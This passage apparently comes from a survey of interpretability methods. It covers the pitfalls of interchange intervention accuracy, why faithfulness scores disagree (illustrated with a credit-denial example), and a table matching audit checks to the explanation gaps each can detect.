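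The conditions are fairly mild, and Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one if the arithmetic is exact.

They also trained such mappings for the task of completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The check therefore failed the kind of control that Adebayo and colleagues introduced.

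One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations that Geiger and colleagues used. Linear mappings can't compute an XOR, so they are less able to do the task themselves. In a model with 410 million parameters, their score roughly tracked the model's ability during training, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no formal reason to prefer linear mappings. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

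A better safeguard is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the mapping on different names, accuracy was low, apparently because the flexible mapping had learned how to handle particular names. Anyone who reports a high interchange intervention accuracy could run this test, and it doesn't require deciding in advance how networks represent information. A control with random weights would also help.

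### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Faithfulness scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. To explain why, Shanklin and colleagues break eight scores down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Some scores test whether the inputs an explanation lists are necessary or sufficient for the output, and others test whether the explanation's numbers predict the size of each change in the output.

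They give an example based on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a denial notice. An applicant's short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. A late payment adds 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure uses Shapley values, which split the 4 equally. Two possible notices then score as follows:

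| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley value | Drop in score if both are fixed | Score if only these two remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, enquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payment, high credit use | 2.5 | 7 | 3 |

The first notice does better when judged by Shapley values, and also on a test of whether the listed reasons are enough to produce a high-risk score. The second does better on a test of what happens when the applicant fixes the problems. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the first notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

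Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree because they test different claims about the model, so more careful measurement won't remove the disagreement. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of the choices. For example, a denial notice should compare the applicant with someone who barely qualified, because it has to explain why this application fell short. They don't think the purpose settles how to treat the 4 points that two factors produce together. Their analysis covers only explanations that select or score inputs, but a similar choice arises with internal mechanisms, where a stand-in may predict small changes well and large ones badly.

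### Which check detects which gap

An auditor who knows which gap matters most can choose a check accordingly. None of those in the table detects all four.

| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement on familiar inputs | Substitution gap in the outputs; coverage gap, if only the explained parts run | Wrong steps with the right outputs; scope and labelling gaps |
| Output agreement on unfamiliar inputs | Scope gap, for the kinds of input tested | Wrong steps; kinds of input that nobody tried; labelling gap |
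| Verification over a region | Scope gap anywhere in the region | Inputs outside the region; wrong steps; labelling gap |
| Interchange interventions | Substitution gap in the steps; labelling gap, if the swap changes the hidden information; coverage gap, if it includes the omitted parts | Scope gap beyond the tested pairs; rival mechanisms; errors hidden by a flexible mapping |
| Compact proof | Substitution and coverage gaps that could change the answer, on any input the proof covers | Labelling gap; rival mechanisms; whether a low bound reflects a bad explanation or a clumsy proof |
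| Random or compiled networks | Faults in a check or an explanation method | Any gap in one particular explanation of a trained model |
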